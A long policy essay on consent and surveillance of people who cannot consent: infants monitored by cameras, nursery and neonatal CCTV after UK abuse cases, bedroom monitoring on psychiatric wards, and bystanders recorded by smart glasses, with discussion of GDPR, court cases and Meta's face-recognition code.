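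COPPA lets only a parent review and delete a child's data. A 20-year-old who wants a company to erase videos of her as an infant has a right to ask for this in Europe, but in the United States she would have to rely on state law or on the company's duty to delete data it no longer needs.

If a friend's toddler spends the afternoon in a nursery with a camera, the camera records him too, and its owners can't consent for him. JD Supra's *From the Mouths of Babes* raises this problem for talking toys, because a parent who enables one has no authority to consent on behalf of other children's parents. The simplest answer is to switch the camera off while the visiting child is there.

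### Parental consent or limits that no parent can waive

American law makes parents the main safeguard, and there are good reasons for this. Families differ in ways that legislators can't foresee. A baby who came home from intensive care with breathing problems may need monitoring that would be pointless for another baby. If parents don't decide, the company often will. Having to ask parents also forces the company to disclose what it collects and who receives it.

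Parents seem to find COPPA's requirements acceptable. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019) surveyed 195 parents about smart toys, using the theory that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the norms of its setting. The requirements generally matched what the parents expected, though their answers varied with the toy, the type of information and the parent's age. Their approval is unsurprising because the rules give parents control. The survey is also several years old and concerned toys, so it is weak evidence about cameras that record children sleeping.

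Parental consent mainly protects families from companies that act without their knowledge, and does little for a child whose parents are keen to use the product. CADE Project's *European Data Protection Board announced guidelines on the processing of children’s data* (2026) notes that the effects of data processing can follow children into adulthood. Few parents setting up a camera before a birth will consider how the recordings might affect their child's job applications as an adult.

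Fixed limits deal with this directly, and every regime in the table has some. Parents cannot authorise a company bound by COPPA to keep recordings indefinitely, or waive the European principle that a company should collect only the data it needs. The disagreement is over how many such limits there should be. India shows the danger of going too far, because a broad ban can block something a particular family needs until an official writes an exemption. Limits can also be too vague to achieve much, as with an American retention rule that sets no maximum period.

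It makes sense for the law to fix limits on how companies store and use recordings, and to leave parents to decide whether to have a monitor and which alerts to use. Diekema's harm threshold rules out overriding parents when nothing seriously harmful is happening. That is a fair objection to a ban on breathing alarms, but a much weaker one to a limit on storage, because the limit binds the company. Parents can still download the videos they want and keep them on their own computer, so they lose only the company's copy. The same applies to limits on selling the data or building a face template that the alarm doesn't need.

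Some parents will want to pay a provider to store eighteen years of clips. If storage is the service, the purpose of keeping the clips lasts as long as the subscription, and neither the American rule nor the GDPR clearly prevents storage for that long. A reasonable limit would be to block any further analysis of the archive and require the provider to ask the child, once she is old enough, whether she wants it kept.

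## Watching without consent in order to protect

A proxy can protect a person only if the proxy means well and knows what is happening to that person. The mother of a premature baby eventually has to go home to sleep, and a nursery worker who hurts toddlers does it when their parents are away. In rare cases the parent does the harm. People who want cameras in these places often argue that the danger justifies watching, whether or not anyone has agreed to it.

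### The protective argument

The argument rests on four premises:

1. The observed person faces a serious risk.
2. A camera would lower that risk.
3. No less intrusive measure would lower it as much.
4. Limits on who sees the pictures, and why, keep the intrusion to what protection requires.

If all four hold, a hospital or nursery may film without consent.

Most of this matches the legal test of proportionality. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, public bodies may interfere with private life only for certain aims, such as protecting health or the rights of others, and only as far as necessary. British courts ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, and whether something less intrusive would do. They also ask whether the measure strikes a fair balance between its benefits and burdens. The four premises omit this last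 question, which the argument needs. A camera in every nursery toilet might reduce a serious risk more than any other measure, but most parents would still refuse it, however few people saw the pictures.

The balance depends partly on how many people a camera observes for each one it protects. If a share *p* of them would otherwise come to harm, and the camera prevents a share *r* of that harm, it has to observe 1/(*p* × *r*) people to spare one. Suppose staff seriously abuse one nursery child in 10,000 each year and cameras would prevent a fifth of the abuse. On those invented figures, nurseries would have to film 50,000 children for a year to spare one. If doctors instead film only children they already suspect someone is harming, and half the suspicions are right, they may need to film only two or three. Filming 50,000 children could still be worthwhile, because abuse can harm a child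 severely, while a playroom camera affects most children very little. But any small drawback for each child, such as the risk of a leak, has to be multiplied by 50,000.

It also matters where the danger comes from. A nurse or nursery worker who would hurt a child has no right to do it unseen. But a psychiatric patient may be at risk from herself, and a camera she does not want then overrides her decision for her own good. Overriding her decision is much harder to justify if she has the capacity to make it.

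### A live picture from every neonatal cot

In 2023 a jury convicted a nurse of murdering seven babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. The public inquiry that followed, led by Lady Justice Thirlwall, published its final report in September 2026. The first recommendation in the inquiry's *Chapter 45* is to fit a live-streaming camera to every cot and incubator in every neonatal unit, "so that parents can observe their baby remotely at any time". The inquiry also recommends ring-fenced central funding, so that all units get the cameras quickly, and says NHS England should publish a roadmap by 31 March 2027.

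The government replied on 15 September. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026), it has begun urgent work on plans for "CCTV, including 'cot cams'", to improve safety and reassure parents, and will respond in full later. These plans are broader than the inquiry's recommendation, which was for a live picture that parents control. CCTV usually means recordings controlled by the hospital.

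The protective argument is hardly needed when the camera is there to let parents see their baby, because the parents are the baby's proxies and most will want the picture, particularly a mother too ill to leave her own ward. A parent who doesn't want it should be able to have the camera switched off. Nurses and anyone else who comes into view, such as a mother holding her baby at the next cot, have little choice about being filmed.

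A live picture is much weaker as protection against a nurse who harms babies. A parent would have to be watching at the right moment and understand what she saw, and few parents can tell a correct injection from a dangerous one. If someone adds insulin to a bag of fluid in another room, the cot camera won't show it. For insulin, the Thirlwall Inquiry recommends filming the fridges and cupboards where hospitals store it and keeping the recordings for at least 28 days. These cameras would record anyone taking insulin without filming any babies, and they would be needed only until staff have to use biometric data to get at the insulin.

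Cot cameras may still deter harm, since a nurse cannot know whether a parent is watching, but how much they deter is unknown. Nurses will reasonably want to pause the video for privacy during some procedures, but a nurse who meant harm would also use the pause button. Showing parents a log of every pause, with the reason, would partly solve this problem.

The premise about less intrusive measures is harder to defend. The inquiry found that the hospital had missed opportunities to act on concerns. To address this, it also recommended that NHS England issue a one-page protocol requiring managers to act at once on any suspicion of deliberate harm that a colleague raises in good faith, even if the manager doesn't believe it or the colleague isn't sure. It recommended that hospital boards monitor every death of a baby or child as well. Neither measure involves filming anyone, and both would probably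 do more than a camera to stop a second or third attack. The case for cot cameras should therefore rest mainly on letting parents see their babies at night, which neither measure does.

In livestreaming, a camera sends a picture and a person interprets it. Its main weakness is that people can't watch every cot all night, whereas AI software could monitor them continuously. Researchers have already estimated babies' breathing and heart rates from video in intensive care. But babies there usually wear sensors that measure these more directly, so video analysis would add little unless it could replace the sensors stuck to their very fragile skin.

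Analysis would also bring problems that a live picture doesn't have. Developers would want recordings to train and test the software, whereas a live picture need not be recorded. Somebody would have to decide who gets the alerts, because a mother at home who reads that her baby's breathing has slowed may panic about something a nurse dealt with two minutes earlier. Software that follows a baby's care would also log how fast each nurse responded, which would make it a system for managing staff. A hospital that installs cot cameras for parents should therefore treat analysis as a separate decision and ask parents about it separately.

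### Nurseries in England

In February 2026 a court jailed a nursery worker for 18 years after he admitted 56 sexual offences, 26 of them connected with his time at a nursery in West Hampstead, London, between 2022 and 2024. *Give parents ‘transparency' over Vincent Chan abuse, new leader is told* (Osley, 2026) reports that police began investigating when a colleague raised the alarm about videos he had made of children on the nursery's iPad. The videos were not sexual, but staff found them distressing. An investigation overseen by Camden council had cleared him three years before his arrest, according to *Nursery abuser cleared by council-overseen inquiry three years before arrest* (Eichler, 2026).

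The case strengthened calls for compulsory CCTV, but it doesn't clearly support them. Good recordings might have helped the earlier investigation, and NDNA, the nursery association, notes that much of the discussion afterwards was about missing or overwritten footage. But a colleague prompted the police investigation, and the abuser had used one of the nursery's own cameras. More devices and stored video of small children would give such a person more to misuse.

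*Letter from Minister Smith to Lord Storey OPQ* links the government's interest in nursery cameras to cases in Cheadle and Twickenham as well as the one in Camden. In Cheadle, a nine-month-old girl died in 2022 after a worker strapped her face down on a bean bag. In Twickenham, a worker kicked and pinched babies. CCTV recorded both and helped to convict the workers, but it did not save the girl or stop the Twickenham worker from hurting one baby after another. A recording that no one watches until later can provide good evidence, but it does little to protect children unless the prospect of being found out changes how staff behave. Staff who lose their temper, or who think they are doing nothing wrong, may not be thinking about the camera.

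Members of Parliament debated compulsory cameras in February 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Nurseries and Early Years Providers* (2026), a former shadow minister for early years recalls discussing them with nursery staff alongside other safeguards, including a two-person rule, powers for the inspectorate, Ofsted, to examine digital devices, and a proper system for whistleblowers. The minister replied that the government had already tightened the rules on recruitment and whistleblowing in September 2025 and made safeguarding training compulsory. These measures are less intrusive than cameras, and a two-person rule also provides a witness who can step in. To be justified, cameras should work better than these measures, or at least add to the protection they give.

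The government appointed an expert panel to advise whether to make CCTV compulsory. Devon County Council's *CCTV and digital device usage in early years settings* invited nurseries and their staff to complete a survey for the panel by 20 March 2026. The Department for Education published the panel's findings on 3 December as *Digital devices and CCTV use in early years independent report* (2026), which covers nurseries and childminders but not school reception classes. The panel also considered the benefits and limitations of video, and made recommendations on phones and tablets, cyber security and data protection.

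The government has so far followed the report with guidance and plans for a pilot. The Department for Education's *Using video surveillance in early years settings* (2026), published the same day, supports nurseries that already have cameras. It covers how to make sure a system serves its purpose, what surveillance cannot do, and how to protect children's privacy. The department will expand the guidance after piloting video systems in early years settings. Until then, the position is much the same as in February, when ministers left the choice to each nursery and said that CCTV worked best alongside training, supervision and a strong safeguarding culture (Parallel Parliament, *Nurseries*, 2026).

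Serious abuse is too rare for a pilot to easily show whether cameras prevent it. Australia's national assessment of CCTV in childcare has this problem even though more than 300 services took part. If one service in a thousand had a serious case each year, fewer than 0.1 cases would be expected in those services during the three months of data collection, from April to June 2026. The assessment can still show what cameras cost, what staff and parents think of them, and who looks at the footage. The Australian Department of Education said there was "no clear evidence one way or the other" about whether cameras make a difference, and few studies of their effect on preventing crime or prosecuting it. It also denied that the assessment was preparing for a national rollout.

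An English pilot would be more useful if it measured things that happen often. Managers could record the hours of video they review and how much rough handling they find. Researchers could compare nurseries that have cameras with similar ones that spend the same amount on staff, and count the concerns staff report in each. If staff with cameras report fewer concerns because they assume someone is watching the video, the cameras could make children less safe.

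South Korea has required cameras in daycare centres since 2015, after a video of a teacher in Incheon hitting a four-year-old caused an outcry. Centres must keep the footage for at least 60 days and must not record sound. Parents who suspect abuse can ask to see the footage. A centre can go without cameras if every parent agrees, whereas in England the nursery decides whether to have them. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld the law in 2017, finding that protecting children justified the burden on staff and parents.

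Recorded abuse by South Korean daycare staff rose in the years after the law took effect. Supporters can say that the cameras uncovered hidden abuse, and critics can say that they failed to deter it. Both may be right, because recorded cases can rise when abuse becomes more common or when more of it is detected. The ban on sound recording is a sensible limit that England could copy, because microphones would pick up staff and parents talking all day. But silent video will miss a worker who threatens or humiliates a child without touching them.

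No manager can watch eight hours of video from every room every day, so there is an obvious case for software that picks out clips to check. Such software could make the protective argument's second premise more plausible. But it would also analyse the behaviour of every child and carer all day, and a nursery would have to justify that analysis as well as the camera.

### Hidden cameras in hospital

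Some parents suffocate or poison their children and then bring them to hospital as if the children were ill. The parent who would normally give permission for observation is then the suspect, and asking for it would alert that parent.

*Covert Video Recordings of Life-Threatening Child Abuse* (Southall and colleagues, 1997) describes 39 young children whom two English hospitals filmed with hidden cameras between 1986 and 1994. Most had repeatedly seemed to stop breathing, and doctors suspected that a parent was causing the episodes. Staff watched the live video from another room so that they could intervene. The researchers also compared the children's histories with those of 46 others whose episodes had a proven medical cause.

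The cameras revealed abuse in 33 of the 39 cases, including 30 in which a parent or step-parent deliberately suffocated the child. The 39 children had 41 siblings, of whom 12 had died suddenly. Doctors had attributed 11 of those deaths to sudden infant death syndrome, but after the filming four parents admitted suffocating eight of the siblings. Eleven of the filmed children had previously bled from the nose or mouth during an episode, and none of the comparison group had.

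Doctors filmed only the children they already had strong reasons to worry about, so the 85% figure shows mainly that their suspicions were well founded, not that 85% of parents in this situation are abusers. The other six families were also filmed in secret. The recordings may have been a relief to them, although a few days without abuse cannot prove that a parent has never abused a child. The comparison group is useful because a sign such as bleeding helps doctors decide whom to suspect, so they secretly film fewer innocent families.

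This case meets the first two premises better than any other use of protective cameras. The risk was death, and staff who saw an attack could stop it. Critics concentrated on the third premise and on the balance. They argued that doctors could have separated the child from the parent and seen whether the episodes stopped. Instead, the hospital left a child alone with someone it believed might suffocate him, so that it could film an attack. In the critics' view, the hospital used the child as bait, and even a quick rescue came after an assault it could have prevented. Critics also thought that secret filming would damage parents' trust in children's doctors, and some argued that the work was research and needed approval from an ethics committee.

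Supporters answered that separation was less gentle than it sounded. If the parents object, a court has to order it, and the court needs evidence. Before the recordings, colleagues and judges often found it hard to believe that an attentive mother could be suffocating her baby. If they sent the child home, the attacks would continue with no nurse in the next room. Separating a child from an innocent mother for weeks also does harm, and the result might still be unclear because natural episodes can stop by themselves. Supporters also argued that the doctors' first duty was to the child, who was their patient.

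The supporters seem right that a hidden camera can sometimes be justified, if separation would not settle the matter and staff can reach the child within seconds. The objection about trust is weaker than it looks, since parents also need to trust that a hospital will protect their child from a violent partner. But a doctor who is convinced of a parent's guilt is unlikely to be a good judge of whether these conditions hold. In England, official guidance later made the police responsible for any such covert filming, under surveillance law and after discussion with doctors and social workers. In effect, people who can refuse the doctor take the place of the missing proxy.

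A hidden camera in hospital also has natural limits that ordinary monitors lack. It films one child for a few days to answer one question, and people watch it throughout. Leaving cameras running in every cubicle in case something turned up would remove most of the justification for using them.

### Bedroom cameras on psychiatric wards

Oxevision, now called LIO, uses bedroom cameras to detect the rise and fall of a patient's chest and the faint changes in skin colour caused by blood flow. Its software calculates breathing and pulse rates from these, so a nurse can check on a patient at night without opening the door.

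The possibility that video monitoring could disturb patients on mental health wards less deserves more weight than critics usually give it. Staff already check patients at risk of suicide, sometimes every few minutes, and night checks can wake them, as they do in care homes. Gooding (2026), in *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings*, lists the aims of such systems as better sleep, fewer assaults, less forced sedation and lower costs. Recent British studies broadly support the claim that they reduce disturbance and make night checks more efficient.

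The studies are mostly poor, however. Gooding cites a systematic review that found nine on this technology, all from the UK. The reviewers rated eight as low quality, and the same eight reported conflicts of interest. They rated the other as high quality. The conflicts of interest are a good reason to want independent researchers to repeat the studies, though they don't make the results false. A new product's maker often has to pay for the first studies because nobody else will. Wards may also buy cameras after an unusually bad year, in which case the next year would probably have been better even without them.

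The statistics are also in dispute. The campaign group Stop Oxevision lists a paper whose title reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies, found no statistically significant association between the system and four of five measures of patient safety. Critics can fairly say that the system is not proven to improve safety, but a result that is not significant doesn't show that the system has no effect, particularly if the studies are small. The fifth measure also needs caution, because if the system did nothing and researchers ran five independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

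In December 2021, Gooding and colleagues held an online workshop in Australia to find out what people thought of the technology. The 16 participants included three people who had used mental health services, seven nurses or nurse academics, two managers and two people from a company that sold monitoring systems. Few Australian psychiatric wards had used the technology, so participants mostly discussed what they expected. The managers and vendors emphasised safety. One manager said that staff in ordinary intensive care "don't blink an eye" at monitoring the body, and implied that psychiatric patients were missing out on a standard of care that other patients get. Nurses were cautious but interested in using the technology to prevent suicide.

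The former patients rejected cameras in bedrooms. One said that no electronic monitoring "will tell you that my hope was just crushed", and that staff could learn this only by talking and listening. This is an objection to the second premise as much as a complaint about privacy. If suicide risk depends on what a patient is thinking, a normal pulse may falsely reassure staff, and a nurse who spends less time with patients may learn less about them. The manager's comparison with intensive care is also imperfect, because patients there are often unconscious and the monitor measures what might kill them.

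The three participants who had been patients are too few to represent patients in general, and all three had worked as advocates. Some patients may well prefer a camera to a nurse opening the door at night. That is a reason to offer them the camera, but it hardly helps decide whether to impose it on other patients.

The most detailed public examination of Oxevision is taking place at the Lampard Inquiry, which is investigating deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), three weeks of hearings in July covered technology and observation, among other subjects. The inquiry heard from staff at the Essex trust, bereaved families and other trusts that use the system. It called a consultant mental health nurse and two biostatisticians as experts. Oxevision's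 maker has also given evidence. Stop Oxevision was a witness and wants the cameras removed, so its summary is partisan, but it links to the transcripts.

Documents disclosed to the inquiry show how the Essex trust handled consent. A 2025 review could offer only "limited assurance" about it. In March 2026, after a complaint from a patient known as Miss B, the health ombudsman ordered the trust to change its policy and to pay her compensation for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her care. The trust then carried out a rapid review, which identified two options: pausing the system or keeping it with immediate controls. The trust kept it, but the camera, previously on by default, now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent.

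Campaigners think this is not enough. In December 2025 a barrister for Stop Oxevision and others asked the inquiry to recommend that the trust stop using the system in bedrooms within three months. In *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech*, NSUN, a network of people who have used mental health services, calls for the system to be removed from the whole NHS. The inquiry planned to hear from the trust's executives in October 2026, after which its chair would consider interim recommendations.

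The change to opt-in consent is hard to reconcile with the argument that Oxevision protects patients. Those at greatest risk of suicide may be the least willing or able to agree to a camera. If the system saved their lives and nothing gentler would, it would be odd to switch it off for them. The trust's new policy makes much more sense if Oxevision is a convenience that some patients will welcome because it lets them sleep. That is a good reason to offer it, but it cannot justify filming someone who has refused.

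Watching without consent could still be justified for a particular patient who lacks capacity and is in immediate danger, if staff have tried or ruled out other measures and a nurse is close enough to respond to an alert. Staff would have to record why the camera was needed and review that need as the patient recovered, perhaps daily. They would also have to keep visiting her.

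## Bystanders who are recorded but never asked

A woman who walks past a man in smart glasses could refuse to be recorded if he asked, unlike a baby or a very ill psychiatric patient. He doesn't ask, usually because there are too many people in the street and occasionally because he expects her to say no.

A child recorded in the street by someone wearing smart glasses can't consent for herself, and the wearer doesn't ask her parent, who may be looking away or absent. Much the same is true of a care home resident with dementia sitting in the lounge when another resident's grandson visits wearing the glasses. For these people, a substitute for consent works only if it reaches someone who can act for them.

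Providers and lawmakers mostly rely on three substitutes for consent: telling bystanders that a camera is recording, treating their presence in public as agreement, and letting them object afterwards.

### The recording light

Meta's AI glasses are by far the most popular, according to Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026). A small white light blinks when they take a photo or video. The light works as notice only if a bystander sees it, knows what it means, has time to turn away and is free to leave. 404 Media reports that wearers have filmed and harassed massage parlour workers, who can't walk out whenever a customer comes in wearing glasses.

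Most people may not know what the recording light on smart glasses means, even if they see it. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) cites a study by the German non-profit HateAid in which 61% of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones.

The figures need some caution because HateAid is campaigning against the glasses and Soares gives no sample size or method. The results also depend on how participants saw the light. People answering a survey pay more attention than people in the street, but a still picture wouldn't show the light blinking. An American survey, *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), is consistent with these figures. It found that 71% of adults were at least somewhat familiar with camera glasses, but only 20% were very confident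 that they could recognise them. This measures confidence, and people's actual performance could be better or worse.

German authorities disagree about whether the light on smart glasses makes recording recognisable. *Debatte um Smart Glasses* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency thinks it does, while Hamburg's data protection commissioner concluded that it doesn't. A German privacy agency quoted in TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit* found the light hard to see, particularly outdoors in direct sunlight. Meta has fixed a trick that let wearers record with the light covered, but 404 Media has reported on people who modify the glasses to disable it. A bystander who sees no light therefore can't be sure that nobody is filming her.

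A sound would help, including for bystanders who are blind. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea have long made a shutter noise to alert people nearby. But neither a sound nor a light is much use to a toddler, whose parent would have to notice it from across the playground.

### What bystanders want

Surveys from opposite sides of the debate have found that most people dislike being filmed with smart glasses. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, opposes product bans. In its survey *An Smart Glasses scheiden sich die Geister* (2026), 76% of people did not want others to record them with smart glasses, and 62% would not let a wearer into their home. Yet 43% had worn such glasses or would like to. Since 76% and 43% add up to 119%, at least 19% of people must be in both groups.

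The Austrian campaign group #aufstehn, which wants a ban on smart glasses, commissioned a representative survey about them. APA-OTS's *Umfrage zeigt* (2026) reports that 69% of people aged 16 and over felt unsettled when someone nearby wore smart glasses, and 41% felt very unsettled. Among those aged 60 and over, half felt very unsettled. Some of these people might still agree if a wearer explained what the glasses were doing, but the results make it hard to assume that silence means agreement.

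Wearers may underestimate this discomfort, because people whose friends also wear the glasses may hear few complaints about them. In an Australian survey of 1,037 adults, described by Nspirement, 95.6% of owners knew someone else who owned a pair.

### Going out in public

A patient who rolls up her sleeve for a nurse holding a syringe consents without speaking. She knows what will happen, the gesture is a recognised way of agreeing, and she could have refused. A commuter who walks past someone wearing a camera doesn't consent in this way. The commuter may not know about the camera, isn't communicating anything to its wearer, and can't stay at home to avoid it.

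She accepts when she goes out that strangers will glance at her and that a tourist may catch her in the background of a photo. The theory of contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, explains why she accepts only a limited amount. People in a street usually forget each other within minutes. A searchable video with her name on it breaks that norm, even though it shows only what passers-by could see.

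The University of Sydney (2026) describes an ongoing study of hundreds of social media videos linked to pick-up artist communities. Men wearing smart glasses approached women to get their phone numbers or Instagram handles, then posted videos of the encounters for entertainment and status. They filmed some of the women at work, at the gym or in swimwear at the beach. The researchers looked for such videos, so the study can't show how common this is among wearers. It does show that a woman who answers a stranger's question may be agreeing only to talk to him, not to appear in front of his followers.

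UK law permits filming people in public without their consent and posting the video, according to The Independent. One woman, Oonagh, reported such a video to Sussex Police and was told they could do nothing. Because the law doesn't require consent, a video's legality is not evidence that the person filmed agreed to it.

Implied consent makes more sense at a venue that has a clear sign at the entrance and whose visitors have somewhere else to go. A comedy club could announce that it films the audience and offer refunds to people who object. Or it could forbid filming, so that a visitor who sees no cameras can reasonably relax. Parents can use such signs to decide for a child, but taking her to a public playground doesn't imply that they consent to her being recorded.

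### Objecting afterwards

European data protection law gives a bystander a right to object, but she can use it only if she knows that she was recorded and who holds the recording. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that she would also have to walk up to the wearer and ask them to delete the footage. Some women will understandably avoid confronting a stranger who has just secretly filmed them.

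Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a bystander can object when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data, but the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds to continue. EU governments want this conditional right to cover AI training too, instead of the unconditional right that the European Commission had proposed.

Even a cooperative company may struggle to find the bystander in its recordings. It doesn't know her name, and she probably doesn't know exactly when the wearer filmed her. Searching for her face would mean analysing everyone else's too, which would be worse for privacy than the recording she complained about. A right to object therefore works best when the company keeps very little footage, or when someone has posted the video and she can point to it.

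A child recorded by someone's camera glasses may be too young to object for years. Her parents may never learn of the recording, and by the time she is old enough, she will not know who made it.

### Signals that a camera could obey

Some people try to protect themselves with software and physical tricks, not all of which work (Fortune, 2026). The article also mentions jokes about singing Disney songs, presumably so that copyright filters would block the video.

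Researchers have worked on more reliable methods, such as a signal that makes nearby cameras blur the person sending it. These methods mostly require the bystander to opt out. She has to get a device that sends the signal, carry it and trust every manufacturer of camera glasses to honor the signal. A signal that identifies her phone could also let shops or stalkers track her.

*See Me If You Can* (2026) tests the opposite approach. Its protocol hides bystanders by default and restores them in the recording only if they consent. The researchers interviewed 18 wearers and bystanders about it, which is enough to learn what worries people but not to estimate how many would accept it. The approach clearly helps children, because a toddler who does nothing stays hidden. The drawback is that a wearer who records a wedding may end up with a video full of blurred guests.

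### When the GDPR exempts the wearer

The leading case on the household exemption, which covers parents who film at home, concerns František Ryneš, a Czech man who put a camera under the eaves of his house after repeated attacks on it. The camera filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult in 2007, the recording helped identify two suspects, one of whom argued that the filming was unlawful. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover the camera because it monitored a public space, so Ryneš had to follow data protection law. The court added that the law could still allow him to film to protect his family and property.

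The EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), adopted on 13 October, gives examples for wearers. The statement isn't binding. The board wants regulators to interpret the exemption narrowly, case by case. The last row of the table goes beyond the board's examples by applying the *Ryneš* ruling to glasses.

| What the wearer does | Exempt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a video only with a relative or friend | Yes | The audience is private |
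| Translates a private conversation for personal use | Yes | The use is personal |
| Posts the video on a public account | No | Anyone can see it |
| Records for work or a political campaign | No | The purpose isn't personal |
| Films continuously on every walk and keeps it all | Doubtful | This resembles Ryneš's monitoring of the footpath |

A wearer who isn't exempt becomes a controller, alone or jointly with others, and has to tell people about the recording. Someone who posts a clip of a crowded street festival can hardly inform several hundred strangers, but they can avoid close-ups, blur faces or film from behind.

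The exemption protects only the wearer. Suppose he looks around a café and asks his glasses what is on the menu. The glasses send a picture that includes six other customers to the company that runs the AI model, which analyses it to answer him. The EDPB cites this kind of analysis as a notable case in which the provider may be a controller. The company may have all the duties under the GDPR and the wearer none. Duties are divided the same way with a baby monitor, except that the parents have an account with the company, while the café's customers have never dealt with it.

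The EDPB adds that such a company should not rely on wearers to inform other people. But the company can reach the café's customers only through the glasses. In December 2025 the Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in a case about body cameras worn by Stockholm ticket inspectors. It held that the cameras collect data directly from passengers, who must therefore get the main information when they are recorded. If the same reasoning applies to smart glasses, a privacy policy on a website won't be enough, and providers will need a signal that people notice and understand.

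### NameTag

In June 2026, WIRED analysed Meta's AI app and found code for a smart-glasses feature internally called NameTag, as reported in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*. Meta had added the code in several updates that year. When active, the feature would identify people seen by the glasses' camera and alert the wearer when it recognised someone. Meta had said publicly that it was still "thinking through" face recognition.

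WIRED found in a second analysis that Meta had released a version of the app without the facial recognition code a day after the report. The app was on more than 50 million phones. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, told WIRED the feature was purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

The components were not active, so the analysis doesn't show that anyone used the glasses to identify strangers. Companies often ship unfinished code that they never switch on. But in April, more than 70 groups had already asked Meta to scrap NameTag, warning that stalkers and abusers could silently identify strangers, according to EPIC's *WIRED* (2026). Two months later, Meta put the code on millions of phones, which is more than most people would take "thinking through" to mean.

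Face recognition also affects people whom the system never names. To find one friend in a crowd, software typically has to measure every face in view and compare each with its stored templates. Nobody in the crowd has given the explicit consent that the GDPR usually requires for this. Limiting the feature to friends who have agreed would keep strangers from being identified, but the software would still scan their faces. The least intrusive version would do the matching on the smart glasses themselves and immediately delete every face that didn't match. Even then, the provider would need a legal basis for processing the strangers' faces.

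### Recorded speech

Silent video of two people talking might be lawful in places where the same video with sound is not. US federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, but California and about ten other states require everyone's consent, at least for private conversations. In Germany, recording someone's non-public speech without authority is a crime with a maximum sentence of three years.

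Glasses make this problem worse because their microphones can pick up people at the next table. The EDPB warns that some glasses can record background conversations that the wearer takes no part in. The wearer then can't rely on the American rule that one participant's consent is enough. Whether he breaks the law depends on details such as whether the speakers could reasonably expect privacy, which people talking loudly on a bus usually can't.

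Using the AI assistant can also create a recording. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that Meta saves the audio of conversations with Meta AI by default and that users have to delete it themselves. A wearer who asks a question in a waiting room may not realise that the recording could include a patient telling the receptionist why he has come.

All-party consent laws come closest to requiring wearers to ask. They work fairly well for a phone call, where the few participants can each answer. In a café they amount to a ban on recording sound, unless the microphone can isolate the wearer's voice and discard the rest. Such a ban would be a serious loss for deaf people who use glasses to caption what others say. Lawmakers could avoid this by treating captions that disappear straight away differently from audio that someone keeps.

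### Courts and regulators

On 26 November 2026, the consumers' association Consumentenbond and two foundations, Offlimits and The Firewall, asked an Amsterdam court to ban sales of Meta's glasses in the Netherlands. Soares reports that they also want changes to glasses already sold and a ban on training AI with recordings of people in the country. The foundations rely on Dutch criminal laws against filming people without their consent (Darroch, 2026, *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*). Meta replied that it had not designed the glasses for secret filming, that it was not responsible for misuse, and that any ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). The court had not ruled by early December, and Soares expects a decision by 24 December.

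The Dutch regulator and government have been more cautious than the campaigners. The regulator examined six models and advised consumers not to buy camera glasses for general use yet. It urged cafés and festivals to ban them through house rules, but said an outright ban was not the solution. In September the cabinet saw no reason for a general ban. Gore-Langton also reports the regulator's warning that nobody may share images from the glasses without permission from everyone shown. Taken literally, this is stricter than the EDPB's statement, which exempts a wearer who sends a photo only to a friend.

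In Germany, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations has sued the company behind Ray-Ban. According to iBusiness' *Smart Glasses* (2026), the case concerns the online shop, which the federation thinks should warn buyers that using the glasses in public can break privacy law. The federation also objects to Meta's advertising and to the design of the recording light. Reports differ on how far the dispute with Meta has gone. iBusiness and Soares describe proceedings as under way, while Bergt (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, describes a lawsuit as planned. A win against Ray-Ban might lead to better warnings for buyers, but it would not stop people from wearing the glasses in public.

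In August, HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, and its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) calls for a German sales ban on one Ray-Ban model. German law prohibits selling devices that are disguised as everyday objects and intended for filming or listening to people unnoticed (Schmidt, *Die Zukunft des Sehens?*, 2026). The glasses look like an everyday object, so the dispute is mainly about what they are intended for and whether the light makes recording noticeable.

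The Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule in 2017 to ban Cayla, a talking doll with a hidden microphone. Smart glasses are a harder case because they have a recording signal, but if most people can't recognise it, the glasses differ less from the doll than they seem to.

Bystanders may also sue. AInauten News' *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that millions of them had no opportunity to consent. Ars Technica reports bans in schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues, and Hamburg's parliament has called for a ban on public transport and in swimming pools.

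### The case for the glasses

Disabled people are among those with the most to gain from smart glasses. Aled Brassington, an optometrist near Manchester, reports that most of his customers for Ray-Ban Meta glasses have a visual impairment or a learning difficulty. One man who can barely read now uses them to hear labels, letters and the small print on medicine packets read aloud. According to SmarterArticles' *Pervert Glasses, Real Harm* (2026), Brassington wrote to the Guardian that press coverage had made his patients worry that strangers would assume the worst of them. One practice can't represent all buyers, and Bitkom's survey suggests that many people without a disability want the glasses too. But a sales ban would take a large benefit away from his customers.

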